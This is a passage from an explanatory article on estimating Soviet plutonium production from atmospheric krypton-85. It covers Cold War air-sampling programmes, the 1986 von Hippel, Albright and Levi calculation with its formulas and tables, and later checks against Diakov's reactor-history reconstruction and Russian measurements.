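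The location of the flights is also uncertain. Schoeppner writes that the Canberras were based in Australia and flew secret missions over the Soviet Union, but gives their range as about 5,800 kilometres. Vladivostok is more than 6,000 kilometres from Darwin, on Australia's north coast. Aircraft based in Australia could have sampled the southern hemisphere, but could not have reached Soviet territory and returned without landing elsewhere to refuel.

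The Music Programme ended in 1958. By then, Schoeppner writes, Britain and the United States had concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons to carry out almost any war plan. Further production no longer changed what a Soviet attack could do, but the American effort to measure that production was just expanding.

### U-2s in the southern hemisphere

American high-altitude krypton flights began in 1957 and 1958, within a public programme to measure fallout from nuclear tests. The fallout research was real, and scientists published the results. It also gave the Air Force an explanation for flying U-2s and long-winged RB-57s in straight lines north and south across the world. The flights were code-named Crowflight, as in "as the crow flies".

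Air mixes slowly between the hemispheres, and most plutonium plants were in the north, so northern samples alone would have overstated the total. The Air Force flew from Argentina from 1958 into 1960, then looked for a base in Australia. The US Embassy asked for one in July 1960, sending a secret memorandum along with the public explanation. Prime Minister Robert Menzies agreed the next day. An Australian Defence Department official doubted that scientists would believe the cover story, since fallout results "would not appear to justify the obviously high cost of the operation".

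The first Australian flights took place that November from East Sale in Victoria. In May 1961 about 500 people demonstrated outside the base against what they called spy planes, although the government had emphasised the flights' scientific work. From September 1962 the aircraft stayed all year, at about $2.4 million a year. Two of them crashed within about a month of arriving, killing four crew members. In 1965 a pilot told the Melbourne *Age* that the flights formed a weekly survey from 80 degrees north to 60 degrees south, on connecting routes flown from Alaska, New Mexico, Panama and Australia. The Air Force ended the Australian operation early in 1966, having decided to move the work back to Argentina. It never told the Argentine government about the krypton.

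Schoeppner writes that U-2s also collected krypton samples over the Soviet Union well into the 1960s, but the records that Dorling and Burr cite suggest otherwise. President Eisenhower suspended photographic flights over Soviet territory after the loss of the U-2 in May 1960, while air sampling elsewhere resumed under the label of weather research. Measuring the world total of krypton-85 did not require flights over the Soviet Union.

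### Samplers in embassies

Some governments did not want American detection equipment on their soil because they were neutral or feared criticism at home, so the Air Force put samplers inside US embassies and consulates. A January 1962 memorandum describes one type, the B/20-4, under the name "heat exchanger". It was about the size of a refrigerator. Burr explains that it could measure rare gases such as krypton-85, and that these measurements could refine estimates of world plutonium production.

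Burr also equates the B/20-4 with the "ground filter units" that the Air Force later placed in embassies to catch dust from bomb tests. A filter cannot catch krypton, so either the B/20-4 had separate parts for collecting krypton and dust, or two kinds of equipment shared the name.

Intelligence services were still sampling air at embassies in the 1990s. Schoeppner reports that Russian intelligence installed equipment from the CIA in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang to find out whether North Korea was separating plutonium at Yongbyon. Outsiders have assumed that the equipment measured krypton-85.

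### Krypton in the official estimates

American intelligence reported its conclusions on Soviet plutonium in a series of National Intelligence Estimates numbered 11-2. One of these, CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2-61)* (1961), dates from September 1961 and became public in 1999. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) is an archive's summary of an American estimate from about the same time. It names two large plutonium sites, one near Kyshtym in the Urals and one north of Tomsk in Siberia, and says there may have been others. It also reports that different kinds of evidence led to different production totals, but does not name krypton as one of those kinds of evidence.

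Krypton could have supplied only the total for the whole country. Dividing it between Kyshtym and Tomsk would have required other evidence, such as photographs or interviews. The estimate counted "plutonium equivalent" because a reactor can use its neutrons to make either plutonium or tritium, which is used in hydrogen bombs. Planners treated 10 grams of tritium as equal to a kilogram of plutonium.

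American officials kept the method secret because the Soviet Union might have begun trapping the gas if it had found out. Dorling quotes a description of krypton measurement as "the deepest secret of AFOAT-1". The Defense Department objected to a 1948 public pamphlet on radioactive waste because it might help the Soviets avoid detection. In 1954, officials worried that figures for contamination in the Columbia River would reveal how much plutonium the American plant at Hanford was making.

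Many of the results are still not public, although the method is. CIA's *Listing Declassified National Estimates* (1996) says that most of the released pages contain deletions. Burr, writing in the late 1990s, reported that the CIA had withheld the estimates' figures for the Soviet bomb stockpile and that the Air Force had refused to release its official history of AFOAT-1's first six years. He also wrote that agencies seldom declassified data from the detection network after analysing it. Most of the July 1960 memorandum to Australia is still secret. The National Archives of Australia confirmed the decision to withhold it in 2016, although the State Department had already released a document explaining that the flights measured a gas from plutonium production.

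## How is plutonium production calculated from krypton-85 in the air?

*Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986) used published data to carry out the subtraction that AFOAT-1 had planned in 1951, then calculated Soviet plutonium production from the remaining krypton-85. It concluded that the Soviet Union had separated at most about 140 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium by the start of 1984, give or take 25 tonnes.

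Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, has chaired the Federation of American Scientists, a group that lobbies on science and arms control, according to Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*. David Albright worked for the Federation, and Barbara Levi was von Hippel's colleague at Princeton. The three wanted to judge whether the superpowers could police a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The United States repeatedly proposed such a ban between 1956 and 1969, and the Soviet Union, whose stockpile was much smaller, refused. In 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said a ban could be one of the first stages of disarmament.

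No inspection system would catch every gram, so *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Scientific American, 1985) proposed a threshold: each side should be able to detect, within a few years, any secret production that added more than 1 percent a year to the other's stockpile. For a stockpile of about 100 tonnes of plutonium, that is one tonne a year, enough for hundreds of warheads but little compared with the existing arsenals.

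Applying the threshold to the Soviet Union required an estimate of its stockpile, which neither government had published. Von Hippel kept promoting the ban. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) recounts how the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who knew of this campaign, arranged for von Hippel to stand on top of the oldest Soviet plutonium reactor after it had shut down.

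### From ships' samples to a world total

Researchers have published measurements of krypton-85 in the air since 1954, usually in picocuries per cubic metre. A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, or 0.037 becquerels. Most of the accurate measurements came from Europe, where a reprocessing plant can more than double the concentration hundreds of kilometres downwind. Von Hippel and colleagues therefore relied mainly on air samples collected by ships on north-south voyages in the Atlantic, in 1964, in 1972 and six times between 1980 and 1983. A Soviet research vessel, the *Akademik Kurchatov*, collected the 1972 samples.

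A sample taken near the equator represents a larger area than one taken near a pole, so they weighted each sample by the area of its latitude band. The share of the earth's surface between two latitudes is half the difference between their sines. For example, the band from the equator to 30° north covers a quarter of the globe.

The northern and southern hemispheres need separate averages because nearly all krypton-85 enters the air in the north. Weiss, Sittkus and colleagues found a sharp jump in concentration at the belt near the equator where the winds of the two hemispheres meet (*Large-scale atmospheric mixing derived from meridional profiles of krypton 85*, 1983). In October 1980, northern air held about 1.5 picocuries per cubic metre more than southern air.

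Krypton also takes time to reach the stratosphere. *Atmospheric Concentrations and Inventory of Krypton-85 in 1973* (Telegadas and Ferber, 1975) contains the only published measurements from that height. The stratosphere then held about 10 picocuries per cubic metre (adjusted to sea-level pressure), compared with about 14 in northern air at sea level. Von Hippel and colleagues assumed the same ratio, about 0.7, for other years.

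The lower atmosphere of each hemisphere contains 41.1 percent of the world's air, and the stratosphere contains the remaining 17.8 percent. In the early 1980s the southern concentration was about 0.85 of the northern one. The world average, as a fraction of the northern sea-level concentration, is therefore roughly

0.411 × 1 + 0.411 × 0.85 + 0.178 × 0.7 = 0.885

Their own figures, which include more detail on the stratosphere, imply that the world average concentration is 0.89 times the northern sea-level concentration. At the start of 1984 the northern sea-level concentration was 20.1 picocuries per cubic metre, so the world average was about 17.9.

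To convert the average krypton-85 concentration into a total, they divided the mass of the atmosphere, 5.2 billion billion kilograms, by the density of air at standard pressure, 1.2929 kilograms per cubic metre. This gives a volume of 4.02 billion billion cubic metres. One picocurie per cubic metre therefore corresponds to a total of 4.02 MCi, and the average of 17.9 picocuries per cubic metre to about 72 MCi.

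### The two-box model

The earliest voyage was in 1964, so they had to calculate the southern concentration for 1955 and 1958. They used a model with two boxes of air, one for each hemisphere. All the krypton enters the northern box, the boxes exchange air at a steady rate, and the krypton decays in both.

Let *T* be 15.5 years, the average lifetime of a krypton-85 atom (its half-life divided by 0.693), and let *τ* be the time the boxes take to exchange their air. Without new releases, the difference between the boxes would shrink with a time constant *T′*, where

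1/T′ = 1/T + 2/τ

The 2 appears because each exchange lowers the northern amount and raises the southern one equally. If the world total has grown steadily since 1950, then after *t* years the difference between the hemispheres, divided by their sum, is

r = (T′/T) × [1 + ((T − T′)/t) × (1 − e^(−t/T′))]

and the ratio of south to north is (1 − r)/(1 + r).

An exchange time of 1.8 years reproduces the south-to-north ratio of 0.85 from the 1980s voyages and makes *T′* about 0.85 years. For mid-1955, when *t* is 5.5, the formula gives *r* = 0.20 and a ratio of 0.67. For mid-1958 the ratio is 0.74. The south lagged further behind in those years than in the 1980s because a larger share of the krypton had been released recently.

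The model fits the earlier voyages less well. It gives 0.80 for late 1964, compared with 0.87 from the ship's samples, and 0.83 for 1972, compared with 0.71. Von Hippel and colleagues point out that these gaps are about as large as the errors of individual measurements, and that a 10 percent error in the southern amount changes the world total by only about 5 percent.

Jacob, Prather and colleagues (1987), in *Atmospheric distribution of 85Kr simulated with a general circulation model*, checked the world total with a three-dimensional computer model of the winds. Their totals for 1981 and 1984 were only 1 to 2 percent higher than those from the simple method, which they called "surprisingly accurate". The agreement was partly luck, because two errors in the simple method offset each other. Von Hippel and colleagues had assumed that the air high above the Atlantic held as much krypton as the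 air at the surface, which made their total too high. They also had no samples from the Arctic, where the model shows high concentrations, and this made the total too low.

### Adding back the decay

To allow for decay, von Hippel and colleagues calculated the releases between two dates as

releases = (I₁ − I₀) + ½ × (I₀ + I₁) × years ÷ 15.5

where *I*₀ and *I*₁ are the amounts in the air at the first and last dates. The difference between them is the growth that the measurements show. The rest of the formula is the krypton that decayed in the meantime. In an average year, one part in 15.5 of the amount in the air disappears, and half the sum of *I*₀ and *I*₁ is the average amount if growth is steady.

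From the start of 1981 to the start of 1984, the northern sea-level concentration rose from 18.5 to 20.1 picocuries per cubic metre, and the world average rose by 1.4. Multiplying the world rise by 4.02 gives an increase of 5.6 MCi in the total amount in the air, from about 66.4 to 72.0 MCi. The average over the period was 69.2 MCi, so 69.2 × 3 ÷ 15.5 = 13.4 MCi decayed over the three years. The world's plants and tests must therefore have released 5.6 + 13.4 = 19.0 MCi.

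The decay is the larger part of this sum and is known more precisely, with a margin of error of 0.5 MCi compared with 1.6 MCi for the growth. It depends on the level of krypton-85 in the air, which the ships measured to within about 5 percent. The growth is less certain because it is a small difference between two large numbers.

Repeating the calculation for every interval up to the start of 1984 gives total releases of 144.8 MCi. Since 72 MCi was still in the air, about half of the total had decayed.

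### Subtracting the other sources

Natural krypton-85 is negligible, at about 14 curies in the whole atmosphere, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *85Kr (krypton-85)*. The table lists the sources that von Hippel and colleagues subtracted, with approximate figures for the large plants.

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Released by 1984 (MCi) |
|---|---|---|
| American plants | Heat output of reactors, reported releases | About 47 |
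| British and French plants | Reactor output, fuel records, reported releases | About 32 |
| Smaller plants in Europe and Japan | Reported releases, fuel records | About 1.5 |
| Tests in the atmosphere | Strontium-90 in fallout | 3 to 4.3 |
| Underground tests | Assumes that all the gas escaped | Less than 1 |
| Leaks from unprocessed fuel outside the Soviet Union | 0.2 percent of the krypton in the fuel | 0.7 |
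| **Total** | | **85.6** |

For most years the American government had published the heat output of its plutonium reactors but not their krypton releases. Heat is a good substitute because every fission releases nearly the same amount of energy. A terawatt-day is the heat that a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces in 1,000 days. The eight original reactors at Hanford had produced 57.1 terawatt-days. At 0.373 MCi per terawatt-day, their fuel released 21.3 MCi of krypton-85. The same calculation agreed well with reported releases from 1971 to 1983 at the other large American site, Savannah River in South Carolina.

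British and French power stations complicated the calculation because their fuel had a higher burnup, meaning that more energy was drawn from each tonne. British fuel gave 350 megawatt-days per tonne in the 1950s and 4,600 by 1980. A tonne of high-burnup fuel contains more krypton-85, but less per unit of heat, because more of the heat comes from plutonium. Plutonium yields krypton-85 in 0.127 percent of fissions, against 0.285 percent for uranium-235. The fuel also spends longer in the reactor, so the krypton has more time to decay.

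The British estimates matched the reported releases closely, but the French ones did not. Until 1978 the plant at La Hague reported releasing about 50 percent more krypton than expected from its fuel records. The French government did not answer repeated requests for an explanation. Von Hippel and colleagues estimated the resulting uncertainty at less than 1 MCi, because the discrepancy had disappeared by 1979.

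The amount of krypton-85 leaking from used fuel was also uncertain. Power stations had built up so much of this fuel that a leakage rate of 1 percent instead of 0.2 percent would have added at least 3 MCi to the other sources and taken the same amount off the Soviet share.

Subtracting 85.6 from 144.8 leaves 59.2 MCi, which they attributed to the Soviet Union.

### From krypton to plutonium

The conversion compares two quantities that accompany the same amount of reactor heat: the plutonium that forms and the krypton-85 that escapes later. In the American production reactors, about 0.92 grams of weapon-grade plutonium formed for every gram of uranium-235 that split, so each gram of plutonium required 1.09 grams of uranium-235. Some of the new plutonium also split, about 0.12 grams for every gram that remained. A gram of uranium-235 gives 0.96 megawatt-days of heat when it splits, and a gram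 of plutonium-239 gives 0.98. The heat for each gram of plutonium is therefore

1.09 × 0.96 + 0.12 × 0.98 = 1.16 megawatt-days

and one megawatt-day accompanies 1 ÷ 1.16 = 0.86 grams of plutonium. On the larger scale, one terawatt-day accompanies 0.86 tonnes.

During the same megawatt-day, 0.936 grams of uranium-235 and 0.103 grams of plutonium-239 split. They produce 0.405 and 0.177 curies of krypton-85 per gram, which gives

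0.936 × 0.405 + 0.103 × 0.177 = 0.397 curies

Von Hippel and colleagues allowed a year between fission and reprocessing. About 6 percent of the krypton decays in that time, leaving 0.373 curies per megawatt-day, or 0.373 MCi per terawatt-day. Dividing the krypton by the plutonium gives the conversion factor:

0.373 ÷ 0.86 = 0.43 MCi per tonne of weapon-grade plutonium

They rounded the Soviet releases to 60 MCi, with a margin of 10, and divided by 0.43 MCi per tonne to get 140 ± 25 tonnes of plutonium. At 8 kilograms each, 140 tonnes would be enough for 17,500 bombs. Their text has "per gram" instead of "per tonne", which must be a slip, since the Soviet Union would then have had only about 140 grams.

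The conversion factor is also uncertain. The used fuel in Schoeppner's table has 110 TBq of krypton-85 for 8 kilograms of plutonium, or only 0.37 MCi per tonne of plutonium. With that factor, the same amount of krypton-85 would correspond to about 160 tonnes of plutonium.

### Why the total is an upper bound

Dividing the total Soviet krypton-85 by 0.43 assumes that all of it came from making weapon-grade plutonium, but some must have come from the fuel of submarines, research reactors, power stations and tritium-production reactors. The same calculation overstates American plutonium production by about a fifth.

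Schoeppner writes that the Soviet Union had been separating plutonium from power-station fuel since 1977. Von Hippel and colleagues had found few signs of this, and they cited an American contractor's report that the country had no commercial-size plant for it. Under their assumptions about power-station fuel, separating a tonne of its plutonium would release roughly twice as much krypton-85 as separating a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium, before allowing for decay. They would therefore have counted each tonne of civilian plutonium as up to two tonnes of plutonium for weapons.

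Trapping the gas would have had the opposite effect, making the plutonium estimate too low. The Soviet Union trapped some krypton-85 and sold it for about $300 a curie. Von Hippel and colleagues assumed that the amount was negligible, as it was in the United States. The price supports this assumption, because the krypton-85 from producing one tonne of plutonium would have cost about $130 million, and buyers are unlikely to have bought much of it.

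### How errors grow in the subtraction

Von Hippel and colleagues assumed that their total for the other sources could be wrong by 10 percent, or 8.6 MCi. If the true figure was 94.2 MCi instead of 85.6, the Soviet share falls from 59.2 to 50.6 MCi, and the plutonium estimate falls by 20 tonnes. The 10 percent error has become a 14 percent error. In general,

percentage error in the Soviet share = percentage error in the other sources × (other sources ÷ Soviet share)

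The multiplier grows as the Soviet share shrinks. It was 2.4 at the start of 1965 and 1.4 in 1984. If the Soviet Union had released only a tenth of the world's krypton-85, a 10 percent error in the estimate of the rest would have caused a 90 percent error in the Soviet share.

The total released also has a margin of error, which was 4.8 MCi in 1984. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combined the two margins by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For margins of 8.6 and 4.8 MCi, this gives 9.8 MCi, close to the 10.2 MCi in their table.

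The table below shows the calculation over time. All krypton figures are cumulative totals in MCi, and the last column is the Soviet share divided by 0.43.

| Date | Total released | Other sources | Soviet share | Plutonium equivalent (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1955 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.6 ± 1.0 | Up to about 1 |
| Mid-1958 | 7.7 ± 3.2 | 7.7 | 0.0 ± 3.3 | Up to about 8 |
| Start of 1965 | 41.5 ± 5.0 | 29.2 | 12.3 ± 5.8 | 29 ± 13 |
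| Mid-1972 | 75.2 ± 7.4 | 52.5 | 22.7 ± 9.0 | 53 ± 21 |
| Start of 1981 | 125.7 ± 4.6 | 74.5 | 51.2 ± 8.4 | 119 ± 20 |
| Start of 1984 | 144.8 ± 4.8 | 85.6 | 59.2 ± 10.2 | 138 ± 24 |

A negative share is physically impossible, so the 1955 result shows only that the Soviet releases were smaller than the errors. For the 1950s, the method can therefore set an upper limit on the plutonium the Soviet Union had separated, but cannot show that it had separated any. The upper limit for mid-1958 is about 8 tonnes, enough for nearly 1,000 bombs.

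The early measurements were the main problem. Von Hippel and colleagues used concentrations of 0.5 picocuries per cubic metre for 1955 and 1.9 for 1958. They read both from a curve that a United Nations committee had drawn through older data, and assumed errors of 50 percent. *Measurements of atmospheric krypton radioactivity* (1977) reports a similar margin for krypton from 1950, at 18 ± 9 decays per minute per millimole, compared with 703 for krypton from 1973. The 1950 figure converts to about 0.4 picocuries per cubic metre of air, almost as much as the 0.5 assumed for mid-1955. Yet Hanford's reactors had produced about six times as much heat from 1950 to 1954 as in all the years before. Either concentration could be wrong by enough to explain why the two are so close.

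American intelligence analysts in the 1950s should have been able to do better, because they had secret records of American plutonium production with which to subtract the American contribution and, later in the decade, samples from high-altitude aircraft.

By the 1980s the air measurements were much better, but the choice of data still mattered. *Concentrations of krypton-85 near the Nevada Test Site* (Grossman and Holloway, 1985) reported 25 picocuries per cubic metre in 1983, while the ships' data gave about 20 for the northern hemisphere. Using the Nevada figure for the whole hemisphere would have added about 17 MCi to the estimated amount in the air, equivalent to 40 tonnes of plutonium. Jacob and colleagues suspected a calibration problem, because laboratories in Germany and Belgium, much closer to the large European plants, had measured less krypton than the Nevada stations.

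The estimate also depends on the volume of the atmosphere. Jacob and colleagues used a slightly smaller mass of air, which lowers the factor of 4.02 to 3.92. By itself, this change would reduce the estimate of Soviet plutonium by about 8 tonnes, but they also found more krypton in the stratosphere, which more than offset the reduction.

An earlier version of the calculation gave a much wider range. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Cutting Off Nuclear Weapons Production at the Source* (1985), Levi and von Hippel attributed 30 to 55 percent of the world's krypton-85 releases up to the end of 1980 to the Soviet Union. The 1986 figures for the same date give 41 percent, with a margin of about 7 percentage points.

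### The yearly rate

Von Hippel and colleagues estimated recent production by comparing the Soviet share at two dates. It grew from 22.7 MCi in mid-1972 to 59.2 MCi at the start of 1984, an increase of 36.5 MCi in 11.5 years, or 3.2 MCi a year. Dividing by 0.43 MCi per tonne gives 7.4 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium a year, about the same as American production at its peak in the early 1960s.

The margin of 2.8 tonnes comes from combining the errors at the two dates as if they were independent. The square root of 10.2² + 9.0² is 13.6 MCi, which is 1.2 MCi a year, or 2.8 tonnes of plutonium. This margin is probably too wide, because an error in the early Hanford releases, for example, affects both dates equally and cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. If the 10 percent error applies only to the 33.1 MCi that the other sources released between the two dates, the margin falls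 to about 0.8 MCi, or 1.9 tonnes a year. That is still nearly twice the one tonne a year that the paper set as the detection target for a ban. The krypton total could therefore be used to estimate the size of the Soviet stockpile, but detecting a violation would have required other methods.

They took the high average as a sign that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had not cut production by the end of 1983. An average over 11.5 years is weak evidence, since production could have been higher at the start and lower at the end. Jacob and colleagues looked at the last few years separately and estimated that Soviet releases fell by a quarter, from 3.19 MCi in 1980 to 2.40 MCi in 1983. At 0.43 MCi per tonne, that is a fall in plutonium production from 7.4 to 5.6 tonnes a year.

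The calculated Soviet decline depends heavily on the estimate of world releases, which came from a straight line drawn through the results of six voyages. On that line, total releases rose by only 0.4 MCi a year between 1980 and 1983. Over the same period, known releases outside the Soviet Union rose by almost 1.2 MCi a year, nearly all of it from La Hague. Subtracting these from the total therefore gave a Soviet fall of about 0.8 MCi. If world releases actually rose faster than the straight line allowed, the Soviet decline was smaller or did not happen.

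## How accurate were the estimates of Soviet plutonium?

The krypton-85 estimate of 140 tonnes of plutonium for the start of 1984 was about 50 percent higher than the best reconstruction of what Soviet reactors had produced by then. The reconstruction is consistent with the estimate, which von Hippel and colleagues had presented as an upper bound. They had no Soviet production records to check it against, so they tested the method on the United States.

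### The American check

American plants had released about 47 MCi of krypton-85. Dividing this by 0.43 MCi per tonne gives 110 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, but von Hippel and colleagues used production records to estimate the stockpile at 90 ± 7 tonnes.

Other fuel accounts for about 12 tonnes of the 20-tonne difference between the two figures. Naval and research fuel released about 2.7 MCi of krypton-85, and power-station fuel released about 0.7 MCi. A later Hanford reactor, which made mostly lower-grade plutonium, added about 1.9 MCi. Without these releases, the krypton method gives about 98 tonnes, close to the 99 ± 5 tonnes calculated from the heat produced by the reactors that made weapon-grade plutonium.

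Most of the remaining gap has causes unrelated to krypton. The reactors used some of their neutrons to make tritium and other isotopes instead of plutonium, which takes about 5 tonnes off the 99. Processing losses, bomb tests and other uses removed about 6 tonnes more, while imports and blending added 2. Krypton measurements cannot show what happens to plutonium after separation, so the fairer comparison is with the roughly 94 tonnes that the reactors made, which the method overstates by 17 percent.

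This was only a partial test, because for most years the American krypton figures were calculated from reactor heat, not measured. The test shows how much other fuel inflates the result, but it does not check the air measurements or the subtraction of one country's releases from another's.

The production figure had better support. Strontium-90 and caesium-137 stay in a plant's waste tanks, and the amounts at Hanford and Savannah River implied that 87 to 95 tonnes of plutonium had been produced, a little below the figure calculated from reactor heat.

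### What Soviet reactors made

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published a total for plutonium production, and few people inside the programme knew the figures. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a former chief engineer of a plutonium plant in the Urals, who recalled that only the facility's director knew the production plans.

The most detailed public reconstruction is *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011), in which Anatoli Diakov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology used declassified documents and memoirs to work out how much power, and therefore how much plutonium, each reactor had produced. The power histories matter because operators ran the reactors far beyond their design power. The first one, at the Mayak complex in the Urals, started in 1948 at 100 megawatts and ran at about 900 from 1965. The large reactors of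 the 1960s made about 0.87 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, almost the same as the 0.86 grams that von Hippel's group had assumed based on American reactors.

Diakov estimates that Soviet and Russian reactors made a total of 145 ± 8 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. Most of the uncertainty is about how quickly operators raised the reactors' power and how high they raised it. About 17 tonnes ended up in waste, manufacturing losses, bomb tests, research assemblies and sunken submarines, which left 128 tonnes in 2010.

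Current figures give the same stock. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page on Russia estimates 193 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2024, of which Russia declares 64.9 tonnes as civilian, leaving 128 tonnes. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) also uses 128 tonnes, citing both the Panel and Diakov. These figures probably repeat one reconstruction rather than independently confirm it.

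### Comparing the same years

The krypton estimate of 140 tonnes is close to Diakov's 145, but the two totals cover different periods. The krypton estimate covers only fuel reprocessed by the end of 1983, while Diakov's total includes later production, which continued until the last Russian production reactor shut down in April 2010. Diakov's yearly tables make it possible to compare the same period.

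| Site | Made by end of 1982 (tonnes) | Made by end of 1983 (tonnes) | Made by 2010 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, in the Urals | 24.1 | 25.0 | 30.9 |
| Seversk, near Tomsk | 37.9 | 39.7 | 68.3 |
| Zheleznogorsk, near Krasnoyarsk | 27.4 | 28.8 | 45.7 |
| **Total** | **89.4** | **93.5** | **144.9** |

The end of 1982 is the better date for the comparison, because the krypton calculation allows a year between fission and reprocessing. The comparison needs no deduction for plutonium lost in waste, because the krypton escapes whether or not the chemists recover the plutonium.

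Plutonium output in the last years of production remains somewhat uncertain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010) puts output after 1994 at 18 tonnes, while Diakov puts it at 15. This difference does not affect the comparison for 1984.

The next table applies the same one-year delay to the earlier krypton estimates.

| Date | Krypton estimate (tonnes) | Diakov's total a year earlier (tonnes) | Excess (tonnes) |
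|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1965 | 29 ± 13 | 12 | 17 |
| Mid-1972 | 53 ± 21 | 41 | 12 |
| Start of 1981 | 119 ± 20 | 77 | 42 |
| Start of 1984 | 138 ± 24 | 89 | 49 |

The krypton estimate is too high at every date, and by 1984 the excess is twice the stated margin of error. Errors in the reconstruction are unlikely to explain the excess, because Diakov's main uncertainties, applied to production up to 1982, come to about 7 tonnes.

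Most of the excess appeared after 1972. Between mid-1972 and the start of 1984, the krypton method gave an average of 7.4 ± 2.8 tonnes a year, compared with 4.2 in the reconstruction. Diakov's tables do support the inference that the Soviet Union had not cut production by the end of 1983, since output began a lasting decline only in 1990. They do not show the one-quarter fall that Jacob's group calculated for 1980 to 1983. However, Diakov assumed steady power between major overhauls, so his tables might not show a modest change.

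### Krypton from other Soviet fuel

Making 89 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium would have released about 38 MCi of krypton-85, at 0.43 MCi per tonne. The calculated Soviet total was 59 MCi, so the other 21 MCi or so must be due to other fuel or to errors.

Reactors for tritium and other isotopes can explain only a little of it. Diakov lists five at Mayak that started before 1983. Even if all five had run continuously at their highest listed power, their fuel would have released only about 2.5 MCi of krypton-85 by the start of 1984, equivalent to 6 tonnes of plutonium. Soviet naval and research fuel would add another 6 tonnes if it released as much krypton as its American counterpart.

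Power-station fuel was probably the largest of these sources. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the RT-1 plant at Mayak had been reprocessing it since 1976. By the end of 2009, Russia had accumulated 47.7 tonnes of civilian plutonium. If RT-1 had separated this plutonium at an even rate, it would have produced roughly 10 tonnes by the end of 1983. Since the krypton calculation can count civilian plutonium double, RT-1 could account for up to 20 tonnes of the excess.

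Together these corrections lower the estimate from 138 to 106 tonnes. The remaining excess of 17 tonnes is within the margin of error, but the corrections are generous, especially for a new plant that may have started slowly. They also cannot explain the excess at the start of 1965, because RT-1 opened more than a decade later. That excess is more likely due to an error in the early air measurements or in the figures for other countries' releases.

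### American intelligence estimates

The official estimates are harder to check. *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, the summary of an American estimate from about 1961, puts the Soviet total of weapon-grade uranium-235 at 76 tonnes by mid-1961 and forecasts 285 tonnes by mid-1966, but gives no total for plutonium. Diakov's tables put Soviet plutonium production by mid-1961 at about 7 tonnes, which is less than the margin of error in the public krypton data for 1958.

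In 1954 the CIA calculated that the Soviet Union could have had 180 bombs of the 1951 types by the end of 1953. Diakov's tables show that it had made about 940 kilograms of plutonium by then, and he reports that plants in the early 1950s lost about 13 percent to waste. The remaining 820 kilograms would have provided about 4.5 kilograms per bomb, close to the 4 kilograms he assumes for an average Soviet test device. The CIA's number was therefore plausible, but this is only a rough check of its plutonium estimate because some of the bombs would also have contained uranium-235.

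### Krypton measured in Russia

Soviet scientists were measuring krypton-85 too. *Krypton-85 in the atmosphere* (2013), by Korsakov and Tertyshnik, reports their institute's results from 1971 to 1995. The samples came from factories that liquefied air to make oxygen and bottled the krypton as a by-product, at Novomoskovsk, south of Moscow, Cherepovets, north of it, and Yerevan in Armenia. Staff collected krypton once a month, waited another month for any radon to decay, and counted the beta particles. Because the factories processed so much air, each sample represented a very large volume.

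On average, the Russian results were lower by a factor of 1.15 than those from Heidelberg and Freiburg in West Germany. Korsakov and Tertyshnik suggest that the cause could be either reprocessing plants near the German stations or a difference in calibration. If nearby plants raised the German readings, the ships' Atlantic samples need no correction. A calibration error at Freiburg would be more serious, because scientists there also supplied the ship measurements of the 1980s.

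Suppose that all the air measurements behind the 1984 estimate were too high by a factor of 1.15. Total releases would fall from 144.8 to 125.9 MCi. The 85.6 MCi from other sources would stay the same, because it does not depend on krypton measurements in the air. The Soviet share would then be

125.9 − 85.6 = 40.3 MCi

which is equivalent to 94 tonnes of plutonium. A 13 percent reduction in the total has cut the Soviet estimate by 32 percent.

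The correction is probably too large, because it leaves only 2 MCi for all the Soviet naval, research, tritium and power-station fuel, even though the result is close to Diakov's 89 tonnes.

In the yearly Russian figures, the average for Novomoskovsk and Cherepovets at the start of 1984 was about 0.72 becquerels per cubic metre, or 19.5 picocuries, only 3 percent below the northern average from the ships. The factors for converting this concentration into a world total differ more. Korsakov and Tertyshnik equate 1 becquerel per cubic metre in the northern middle latitudes with 86 MCi worldwide, while the factors used by von Hippel's group give 97 MCi for the same average over the whole northern hemisphere. The Russian factor is lower because krypton-85 is most concentrated in the middle latitudes, where the factories stood. It gives 62 MCi in the air at the start of 1984 instead of 72.

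We can keep the earlier calculation up to mid-1972, which gives about 46.6 MCi of krypton-85 in the air at that point, and use the Russian data for 1981 and 1984. The amount in the air then increases by 15.5 MCi between mid-1972 and the start of 1984. Another 39.7 MCi decays over the same period, so the world's plants and tests released 55.2 MCi. Other countries and tests account for 33.1 MCi of this, which leaves 22.1 MCi for the Soviet Union, compared with 36.5 MCi in the earlier calculation. Adding the 22.7 MCi it released before mid-1972 gives a Soviet total of 44.8 MCi, which corresponds to 104 tonnes of plutonium. The estimated average production rate after mid-1972 falls from 7.4 to 4.5 tonnes a year, close to the reconstruction's 4.2.

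This fits the reactor histories well and leaves about 6 MCi for other fuel, but the fit does not prove that the Russian measurements were more accurate. Korsakov and Tertyshnik cite later Russian measurements, from 2006 to 2008, that were 10 percent above European ones. Differences of this size between laboratories can change the estimate of Soviet plutonium by tens of tonnes.

The method gave the right order of magnitude and a valid upper limit without any access to Soviet plants. The near-match between 140 and 145 tonnes is a coincidence, because the krypton estimate was about 50 tonnes too high for 1984 and Soviet and Russian reactors made about that much more before they closed. At 8 kilograms per bomb, the overestimate was equivalent to about 6,000 bombs.

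## Can plutonium separation be hidden from krypton-85 monitoring?

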